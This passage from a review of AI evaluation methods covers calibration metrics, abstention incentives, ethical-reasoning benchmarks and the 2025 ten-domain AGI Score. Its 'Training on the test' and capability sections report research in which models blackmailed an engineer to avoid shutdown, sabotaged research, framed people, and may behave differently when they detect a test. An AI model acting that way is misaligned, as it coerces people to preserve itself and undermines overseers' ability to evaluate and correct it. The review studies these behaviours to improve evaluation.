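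Equal-sized groups, as in HLE, avoid nearly empty groups but split up answers that share the same confidence. If an evaluator cuts the 100 answers in the example into groups of ten, with ties in random order, some groups of 50% answers will contain six or seven right answers and others three or four. The flat confidences then no longer score 0, a score that depended on putting all 100 answers in one group. Their expected ECE is about 0.12. The ECE of the informative confidences rises less, to about 0.09, so they now rank first.

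This probably matters little on HLE while calibration errors are in the tens of percentage points, but it will matter more if they fall. *AssertBench* (2025) uses groups of 50 in a similar calculation. With groups of that size, a perfectly calibrated model that was 50% sure of every answer would still have an RMS calibration error of about 7 percentage points by chance.

### Guessing and abstaining

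A system can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. HLE gives no credit for this, and its rule for missing confidences can make a cautious model look overconfident. If a model replies "I don't know" and leaves out the percentage, the grader marks the answer wrong and enters a confidence of 100. If an otherwise perfectly calibrated model did this on a tenth of the questions, its RMS error would rise from 0 to about 32. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) instead drops answers without a valid confidence from its calibration figures.

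Accuracy scores discourage abstaining more directly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. With one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess can only help. Their remedy is to deduct L points for a wrong answer and tell the model so in advance. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is then worth

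p − L(1 − p)

on average, and abstaining is worth 0. Answering pays only when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how stating the scoring rule affected two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The prompt first gave no scoring rule, then made clear that there was no penalty for guessing.

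| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty for guessing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No penalty for guessing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a stated rule, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were given a reason to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead. Its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

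As a simple safeguard, the researchers then had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule stated, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering. This is evidence of overconfidence that doesn't depend on the models' stated confidence percentages. The researchers concede that ordinary users rarely specify a penalty, so good behaviour under stated rules may not carry over to ordinary use.

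HLE's calibration error cannot replace a hallucination measure such as the sub-score in the ten-domain AGI Score of 2025. The same article points out that a model could invent every answer, give each one 0% confidence, and have a calibration error of 0. A model that was always right but always gave 0% confidence would have the highest possible calibration error without inventing anything.

### Stated and internal confidence

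A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who can see these probabilities can use the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence, instead of asking the model for a percentage. The two methods can give very different results. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A measure based on their internal probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

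Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change a model's internal probabilities, so they are not a fixed standard either. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the pretraining objective. If raising or lowering a model's probabilities across the board would improve its predictions, pretraining should already have made that change. Reinforcement learning has different objectives and does not guarantee good calibration.

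Post-training can also improve stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to report its confidence, which cut the rate of confident errors by more than a factor of ten without loss of reasoning accuracy. Most of the remaining errors came with low confidence. A developer may not need to retrain the model. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reduced the ECE from 0.143 to 0.073 by adjusting the percentages after the model had produced them.

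### Self-monitoring or a reporting habit

Those results support two opposed readings of a calibration score. One is that calibration shows self-monitoring, which psychologists count as part of metacognition. A generally intelligent system would need self-monitoring to know when to check its work or ask for help. The training experiment offers some support for this reading, because its analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model already had information about its likely errors before the training, and that the training mainly improved how the model put that information into words.

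*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text. On this account, the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right, and its self-assessments get worse on unfamiliar material. If a developer can halve the calibration error by adjusting the stated percentages, the error is a poor measure of any ability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that good calibration can require very little knowledge. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows some has to determine its confidence.

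The worked example suggests that each side is right about a different part of the score. Changing 90% to 84% and 10% to 16% would correct a reporting habit and reduce the informative confidences' ECE to 0, but would improve their Brier score by only 0.0036. Relabelling could not turn 50% on every answer into the informative set, because every answer would get the same new confidence. Separating likely correct answers from likely wrong ones, which improves the Brier score by 0.1156, requires information about the individual answers.

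Separation is therefore the better evidence of self-monitoring, though a system could achieve some of it by recognising hard questions. A stricter test would use questions that are equally difficult for other systems and check whether the system's confidence still predicts which ones it gets wrong. An evaluator could also run this test on new subjects, where habits learned from familiar questions should help less.

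## Ethical reasoning tests

In a typical test of ethical reasoning, a model is given a situation and asked what someone should do, or whether what they did was wrong. Many of these questions have no answer that everyone would accept, unlike the factual questions in a calibration test. A model can also give an acceptable answer without understanding the case.

### Performance and competence

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models are morally competent. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing those answers based on morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), published by co-author Joshua May's university, gives the example of an AI that allocates organs for transplant. No set of test cases could cover everything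 such a system would face. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale.

Testing for competence is hard partly because a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem. Contamination makes imitation easier, so Haas and colleagues want new cases, written to mislead a model that gives whatever answer the tester seems to want. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and complicated family relations, which a model relying on resemblance might mistake for incest. They also want testers to repeat each case in different wordings and formats. In one experiment they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they were asked for a multiple-choice answer or a brief open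 reply.

Moral judgments also depend on many details at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie helps plan a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap proposes running the same scenario many times with relevant and irrelevant details swapped in. A competent model's judgment should change when the party is added but not when the day changes. Testers need to vary both kinds of detail, because a model that condemned every lie would pass all the checks on irrelevant ones.

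Some tests already use pairs of this kind. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a comparison of ways to prompt models on moral questions, includes a pair in which someone puts shampoo in a woman's coffee in one version and sugar in the other. In another pair, someone lights a cigarette either while getting into a taxi or while leaving it. Prompting with a role produced correct answers on both pairs, while prompting for self-correction produced wrong ones, so the score depends on the prompt here too.

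The evidence on whether irrelevant details affect models' moral reasoning is mixed. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When eight models listed the morally relevant features of a situation, irrelevant changes altered how many features they listed but had little effect on the content. The two results are compatible, because a model could identify the same features each time and still weigh them differently.

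The remaining problem Haas and colleagues describe is pluralism, since moral views differ between cultures and areas of life. They suggest that a global effort to develop culturally specific tests may be the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty with the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no settled one. The overview adds that some people reserve "moral competence" for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. No behavioural battery could establish competence in that sense, but the roadmap's tests could provide real evidence of sensitivity to relevant considerations, which is a weaker requirement.

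### How graders score moral answers

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's moral judgments match people's. This makes grading easy, but it assumes that the people who supplied the answer key are right. A key based on majority opinion in 1850 would probably have marked support for women's suffrage as an error. The key also depends on which population supplies the answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites an analysis of Delphi, a model trained on five moral reasoning benchmarks, which found that its principles matched liberal Western views, such as putting autonomy ahead of community.

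A second approach grades responses against a list of points that a good analysis should contain, rather than against a verdict. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model checks whether the response meets each criterion, and a response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one. The method allows for disagreement about the verdict. When two groups of experts wrote high-quality analyses of 30 cases, arguing for opposite conclusions, their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference.

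Such a rubric still assumes that the experts listed the right points and worded them fairly. Zhu and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, after leading models had scored only about 60 to 75 on MoReBench. The benchmark's instructions require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against that rule and rewrite those that broke it, with a second model reviewing the changes. This process changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 on the same answers.

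The scores may have risen because the original criteria were needlessly narrow, as Zhu and Lazar argue, in which case the models deserved more credit all along. But a more general criterion is also easier to meet, and a language model proposed the new wording. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and the far larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Basic moral analysis may be easy for language models, but with scores this close, the test can barely distinguish between them. Zhu and Lazar add that nobody gave people the same task, so it is unclear whether even the original scores were above or below human level.

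Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, and four small ones 81% to 86%. The small models' analyses of the dilemmas had scored only 53 to 58 on the original rubric, so listing considerations and building an argument from them are evidently different tasks. Anyone who reports "ethical reasoning" as one number has to choose which of the two to measure.

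A third approach grades the reasons directly. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score five abilities: identifying morally relevant features, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when more information is needed. They object to dilemmas in which the important features are already highlighted. Nurses and managers often have to notice a moral problem for themselves, and a test that states the problem at the start does not measure this ability.

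Grading a system's reasons assumes that graders can tell good reasoning from good writing. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated an AI's explanations of why acts were wrong more highly than explanations written by people, by a wider margin for moral transgressions than for breaches of convention. The paper suggests that the AI's justifications may have been more impartial and nuanced. Fluency could also explain some of the preference, as it can in ratings of conversation. May objects that plausible advice is not enough to justify calling a model a moral expert, because "you can perform well but not understand".

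### Questionnaires and behaviour

Some evaluators give models the questionnaires psychologists use to measure people's attitudes, which avoids the need for a right answer. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked whether the results predict what models do. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, five times each, and paired each questionnaire with a practical task.

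If the questionnaires were valid, models that scored high on a trait would also show more of it in a matching task. In the sexism task, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypical words. In the racism task, the models recommended neighbourhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race, and the researchers measured whether white users got better-off areas. In the morality task, the models advised people on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o rated how far the advice affirmed values such as care or respect for authority.

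For racism and sexism, questionnaire scores had weak to strong negative correlations with behaviour in the tasks, so models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. On morality, the link between the models' questionnaire answers and the advice they gave was weak or negative.

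The same questionnaires had passed a more conventional check. In people, sexism and racism scores tend to rise together, and they did so across the models too, with a correlation of 0.47. Two other relationships known from people also appeared. An evaluator who ran only this check would have found part of the expected nomological network and had no warning that the scores failed to predict behaviour. The pattern might arise because training teaches models to reject offensive statements in general, which would make all the questionnaire scores move together. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

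Reliability was also uneven. When the researchers changed the punctuation at the end of a prompt, most models kept at least three-quarters of their answers. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

The study used one practical task for each trait. It compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 16 models, leaving out one that could not follow the task instructions. A different measure of sexism might have given a different correlation. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to use questionnaire scores for an ethics domain unless the evaluator has checked them against behaviour.

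### Training on the test

Even a test of behaviour can stop being informative once developers train on cases like it. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

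Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Yet training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. An evaluator with only the test results would have seen an almost perfect score and missed most of the problem.

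Training worked better with quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice without having to act itself. With about one twenty-eighth as much data, this training matched the best result on the three scenarios and did better on an audit. Since training on moral reasoning improved conduct, the two are not entirely independent in these models. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

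Models can also sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. To limit this, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They suspect that before this training, the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, an artificial-looking test can make a model look worse than it would be in real use, while a model that detects what its testers want may look better.

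### Ethics scores and general capability

A model's ethics score may rise just because the model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests into one capability score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. Then they correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

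*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis of up to 22 later models. It measures capability with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better on the ethics or safety measure.

| Study | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
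| Ren and colleagues | Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Ren and colleagues | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Ren and colleagues | Not repeating back the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | Judging safe and unsafe agent records correctly (R-Judge, balanced accuracy) | 0.71 (MMLU only) |
| Wang and colleagues | Recognising safe records as safe (R-Judge, specificity) | 0.16 (MMLU only) |
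| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 |

The correlation of 0.82 for ETHICS is about the same as the one Ren and colleagues cite between two American college entrance exams in mathematics. They suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability and scores on tests of conduct do not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation for each test. MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, so a correlation of −0.50 between rankings does not mean that more capable models were much more harmful.

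Wang and colleagues' two R-Judge figures support the warning, because they come from the same verdicts by the same models, scored under different rules. The benchmark's headline measure, F1, has a worse flaw. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. Correlations also depend on which models are sampled. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks with seven models, but 0.02 with 18. Their correlation of −0.44 for blackmail and leaks, from 21 models, could also change with a different selection.

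*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) compared how nine models responded to misleading pressure on factual and moral questions. More capable models gave way much less on factual questions (a correlation of −0.78), but there was almost no correlation between capability and giving way on moral questions (0.03). The models' initial accuracy on the moral questions was 50.3%, close to chance, so some of the correct answers they abandoned may have been guesses. However, even when highly confident, models gave way more on moral questions than on factual ones, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

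### Ethics in an intelligence score

The simplest argument against an ethics domain is that intelligence and goodness are different qualities. A successful swindler may know exactly what the victim would consider a betrayal and use that knowledge to avoid suspicion. Kutasov and colleagues quote similar reasoning from a model, which notes that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" and then decides that its mission is more important. A grader looking for moral considerations would give the model some credit for identifying the relevant one.

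If an ethics domain includes both reasoning and conduct, its score can hide large changes. Suppose an older model scores 60 for moral reasoning and 80 for conduct, and a more capable successor scores 90 and 50. The average is 70 both times. ProMoral-Bench combines moral judgment and safe behaviour in a total of this kind, but always reports the two parts beside it because models with equal totals can have different profiles. The difference is even harder to see once the total is combined with other domains in an AGI score.

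Leaving conduct out avoids the mixture, but if moral reasoning tests mostly track general capability, as ETHICS did, an ethics domain may count reasoning twice, as one built on BBQ would. Correlation alone is a weak reason to drop a domain, because a single general intelligence would make all the domains correlate. The evaluator would still have to show that the ethics test measures something the other domains miss. MoReBench provides some evidence of this, since mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict its scores. However, a noisy or badly worded rubric would also weaken those correlations, and Zhu and Lazar's rewrite suggests that the wording had a considerable effect.

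The best argument for including ethical reasoning in a test battery is that it is part of understanding other people. A system that cannot tell that a joke will humiliate someone, or that a shortcut breaks a promise to a customer, lacks an ability that most adults have and many jobs require. Ren and colleagues mention a distinction between cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, and compassionate empathy, which includes wanting to help. Cognitive empathy is arguably part of intelligence. Compassion matters at least as much to anyone deciding whether to trust a system, but it concerns motivation, and an evaluator can report evidence about it separately.

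Treating ethical reasoning as social understanding would also change what counts as a correct answer. An evaluator could ask which action most people in a given community would object to, and why, instead of which action is right. Majority opinion is the proper answer key for that question, though it is a doubtful guide to what is right, and the key could differ between communities. The evaluator would still have to choose which communities to include. *Governing AI through character* uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral views into a portable score or principle, and argues that this process determines which forms of disagreement people can still act on.

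A high score for social understanding would not show that a system behaves well. The gap between steps that Reynolds describes is easy to miss when the same broad word, such as "ethics", is used for both sides. For example, one study of ethics may grade advice while another records what a system did with access to someone's email.

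## The ten-domain AGI Score of 2025

A system could do well on tests of conversation, calibration and ethics and still forget each user as soon as a chat ends. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, a group of 33 made up mostly of AI researchers, published a battery intended to cover human cognition much more fully. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. Their AGI Score runs from 0% to 100%, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

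Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economics out of their definition. They test abilities that educated people commonly have, not the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they don't offer the score as a forecast of automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares this approach with two others. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates the depth and breadth of a system's performance, while the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Aguilera Briones concludes that the three measure different quantities, so a score of 57% on this battery doesn't contradict a different result under another definition.

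### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts more than 80 narrow abilities in the theory, beneath its broad abilities and general factor. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now draw on CHC theory. Kevin McGrew, who helped combine the theory's two parent models, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

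Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each 10 points.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
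| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information between sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, making and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking, judging rhythm | 0 | 6 |
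| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from sight and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Ten of these points were for visual and auditory processing, and two were for working memory.

The theory gives the battery better content evidence than most AI benchmarks have, because it supplies a reason for most of what the battery tests. It doesn't show that abilities divide up the same way in AI systems, which only data from many systems could establish. Hendrycks and colleagues also went beyond the theory in places. They name a matching narrow ability for many items, but none for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), planning, adapting to changed rules, a natural-sounding voice or avoiding hallucinations. Those five account for 11 of the 100 points.

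The score also depends on how finely Hendrycks and colleagues divided the broad abilities. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes memory storage and retrieval as parts of a single broad ability in CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two, which doubles that ability's share of the total because every domain gets 10 points. Conversely, their speed domain merges processing speed with reaction speed, which the theory lists separately.

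### Two memory domains in detail

To test memory storage, a grader presents information in one session and asks about it in a later one, with external tools switched off. Four of the ten points are for associative memory: two for linking things such as names, faces and voices, one for following a user's preferences, and one for carrying out a procedure the user has taught. Three are for remembering the gist of a story, a film and past conversations. The last three are for exact recall of a short text, a set of words or pictures, and a diagram.

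In one item, the system reads a new 3,000-word story with interlocking plots and must answer questions about the characters after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In another, a user asks the system to always use the Oxford comma, then checks a week later whether it still does so without a reminder. The system must also recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be correct.

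GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that these models' knowledge is fixed after training, so each new session starts afresh. (Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) The zeros are plausible for the bare models, but the instructions leave graders unsure how to apply them to a model. A person gains 48 hours of experiences by living through two days, but a model has experiences only when someone runs it, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how much text, sound or video would be equivalent.

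Memory retrieval has six points for fluency and four for avoiding hallucination. Each fluency point comes from a short task, usually with a limit of 60 seconds, such as listing uses for a pencil, naming ways to get a reluctant child to school, or drawing as many designs as possible from four straight lines. A system earns the point if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. Both models got four of the six, but the paper gives only this subtotal, so readers can't tell which tasks each model failed.

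The hallucination points depend on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used in their guessing experiment. A system earns the points if, without searching the web, it invents answers to fewer than 5% of the questions. Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's rate above 30% and report that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less. The score would not reflect some of that difference, because a model at 6% would miss the threshold, as GPT-5 does. A model that declined every question would meet it. GPT-5-mini guessed far more often when Kalai and colleagues made clear that guessing carried no penalty, so a grader's choice of prompt could decide whether a model near the threshold earns four points.

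### Grading without a fixed test

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give sample questions, but they do not provide a dataset or an automatic test. Anyone can write similar questions, put them to a system and judge the answers. The appendices also set a threshold score on an existing test for many items.

| Item | Points | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | Top grade on American Advanced Placement exams in two of three sciences |
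| Arithmetic | 2 | Above 95% on GSM8K |
| Essay and other writing | 3 | At least 4 out of 6 on essay prompts from the GRE, a graduate admissions test |
| Induction | 4 | 90th percentile among people on pattern puzzles, half of them in words and half in pictures |
| Transcribing clear speech | 2 | Less than 5.83% of words wrong |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Above 80% on each of five benchmarks |

Meeting some of these thresholds is enough to earn the points, provided the grader has checked for memorisation. Others, including those for visual reasoning, are only a minimum, and the grader has to judge whether the system can really do the task.

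The main advantage is protection against contamination. A grader who suspects that a developer has trained on a published test can reword the questions or write new ones. When a benchmark leaks or becomes too easy, graders can switch to a better one without changing the definition. The protection is only partial, because several thresholds use public datasets, including GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues suspected of contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for robustness checks in such cases but don't specify what a model must do to pass.

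The two sets of induction puzzles are private, which makes contamination less likely but means outsiders can't reproduce those four points exactly. They would have to use other puzzles, which might be easier or harder.

Grading by hand makes the total less reliable. Two graders may write questions of different difficulty, and may disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds robotic or whether a summary captures a film's themes. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could get different totals, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. They report neither a margin of error nor a measure of agreement between graders. Suppose that 20 of the 100 points are borderline, and that each of two graders awards each of those points half the time, independently. The difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If one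 grader were consistently strict and the other consistently lenient, their totals could differ by up to 20 points. GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 is larger than that, but differences in grading could account for a lead of 3 or 4 points between two newer models.

GPT-5's total fell from 58% to 57% between versions of the paper. The first version's summary table gave it 5 points for working memory, but the scores in the detailed table for that domain added up to 4 (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for vision and 1 for combining senses). A later version corrected the summary and the total, and Khoja and Hiscott were already using 57% on 22 October 2025. The change looks like a correction of an addition error, not a reassessment of GPT-5's abilities.

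The thresholds also make progress look less gradual than it is. On part of SPACE, one of the five visual reasoning benchmarks, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for GPT-4o and 70.8% for GPT-5, compared with a human average of 88.9%. The improvement added no points because 70.8% is still below the 80% threshold. For visual perception, a system gets two points if it is proficient at one of five tasks and four if it is proficient at all five, so a model that went from one task to four would keep the same score.

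A total of 100% is also a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. *A Definition of AGI* describes someone who scores 100% as "highly proficient" across everything the battery covers. A person of exactly average ability would earn only half the induction points. Another item requires a short video of someone typing, or of a bear catching a fish, which few people could produce without tools. The paper acknowledges that people often need tools to turn ideas into pictures, but includes image and video generation as an important part of general intelligence today.

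Official scores for newer models are missing. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used their 2025 scores. In the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses, without grading it, that GPT-5.4 with an agentic harness would score higher, especially on memory, but below 100%. Since anyone may grade a system, a score for a 2026 model would mean little without the grader's name, questions and settings.

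### What the points reward

Each of the ten domains contributes 10% of the total, so speed and hearing count for as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they didn't want to assume which abilities matter most. They explain that reasoning tests predict people's results on other cognitive tests well, but may not do so for AI systems. Reynolds objects that equal weights aren't neutral, since they amount to a strong claim that all ten domains matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

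Reynolds proposes basing each ability's weight on how closely it correlates with the general factor in people, then adjusting for how much the other abilities depend on it. The suggested weights include 14% for reasoning, 8% for hearing and 6% for speed. But Reynolds also lowers the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, even though the inability to retain anything is Reynolds's main example of a weakness that equal weights understate. Human data can therefore justify unequal weights without supporting the particular correction a critic wants.

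The weights look odder inside the domains. Skill with a mouse pointer, which a grader might test by asking the system to draw as many circles as it can in 30 seconds, carries one point, the same as planning. Natural-sounding speech carries two, the same as deduction. These weights would be easier to defend if the paper had shown that a point means the same amount of ability in each case, but it doesn't claim to have shown this.

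Vision counts for more than its nominal 10% of the score. Besides its own domain, it accounts for four points of working memory and two of induction, and it affects several speed tasks. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text, and they suspect that the remaining weakness is in perception, not reasoning. If so, GPT-5 lost reasoning points because of weak visual perception, which is the kind of construct-irrelevant variance Messick warned about.

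The same problem arises when the score is applied to people. A blind historian would lose the 10 points for visual processing and the 4 for visual working memory, and so could not score above 86%. Nobody would conclude that the historian lacks general intelligence. One could reply that the definition describes a typical adult with typical senses, but then a total below 100% may reflect either a missing sense or a lack of intelligence, and the total alone can't show which.

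Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skill because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but it proposes a generality score for computer models that includes sensory and motor ability, on the grounds that human thought is rooted in perception and action. CHC theory contains physical abilities but doesn't settle whether general intelligence includes them, so each group had to decide.

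The battery has no separate ethics domain either. A model earns the two points for common sense only if it scores above 80% on the commonsense morality questions from ETHICS and does well on everyday physical reasoning. Theory of mind is worth another two points, under reasoning, and recognising emotions in faces is part of visual processing. This resembles treating ethics as social understanding. It also avoids giving a whole domain to ETHICS, since Ren and colleagues found that scores on that test closely follow general capability. But a model would lose no points for blackmailing someone, even if it recognised that blackmail was wrong.

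The battery has no separate domains for dialogue coherence or calibration. It gives one point for natural conversation, but that item tests whether a spoken exchange flows without long delays or interruptions, not whether the system contradicts itself. A system's confidence affects its score only indirectly, through hallucination. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. One of Todd's examples of what AI systems still did badly is organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which takes more than a couple of days. The closest item in the battery is planning, which is worth one point and doesn't require the system to carry out its plans.

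### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses a strength to cover a serious weakness. One example is relying on a long context window, which lets a model take in a large amount of text at once. A user can paste in an entire codebase or months of correspondence, and the model appears to remember them. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

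*A Definition of AGI* argues that long contexts and search are brittle workarounds for weak memory. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that build on weeks of experience. Search can supply public facts, but it hides that the model can't reliably retrieve what it already knows and has no lasting record of its own interactions. Reynolds adds that if a model answers accurately with search and hallucinates without it, its score with search measured the database.

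One argument against penalising workarounds is that a behavioural test is meant to measure what a system does. Suppose a product saves a note that the user likes Oxford commas, adds it to every later prompt, and is still using the commas a week later. Someone judging only the writing couldn't tell whether the preference was stored in the model's weights or in a text file. People also keep notes, and nobody calls them unintelligent for it. A grader who fails the product is judging its internal process. Block's lookup machine gives some reason to do that, since good replies can come from a process with no intelligence. But that machine replays stored conversations, which is very different from saving a relevant note and applying it.

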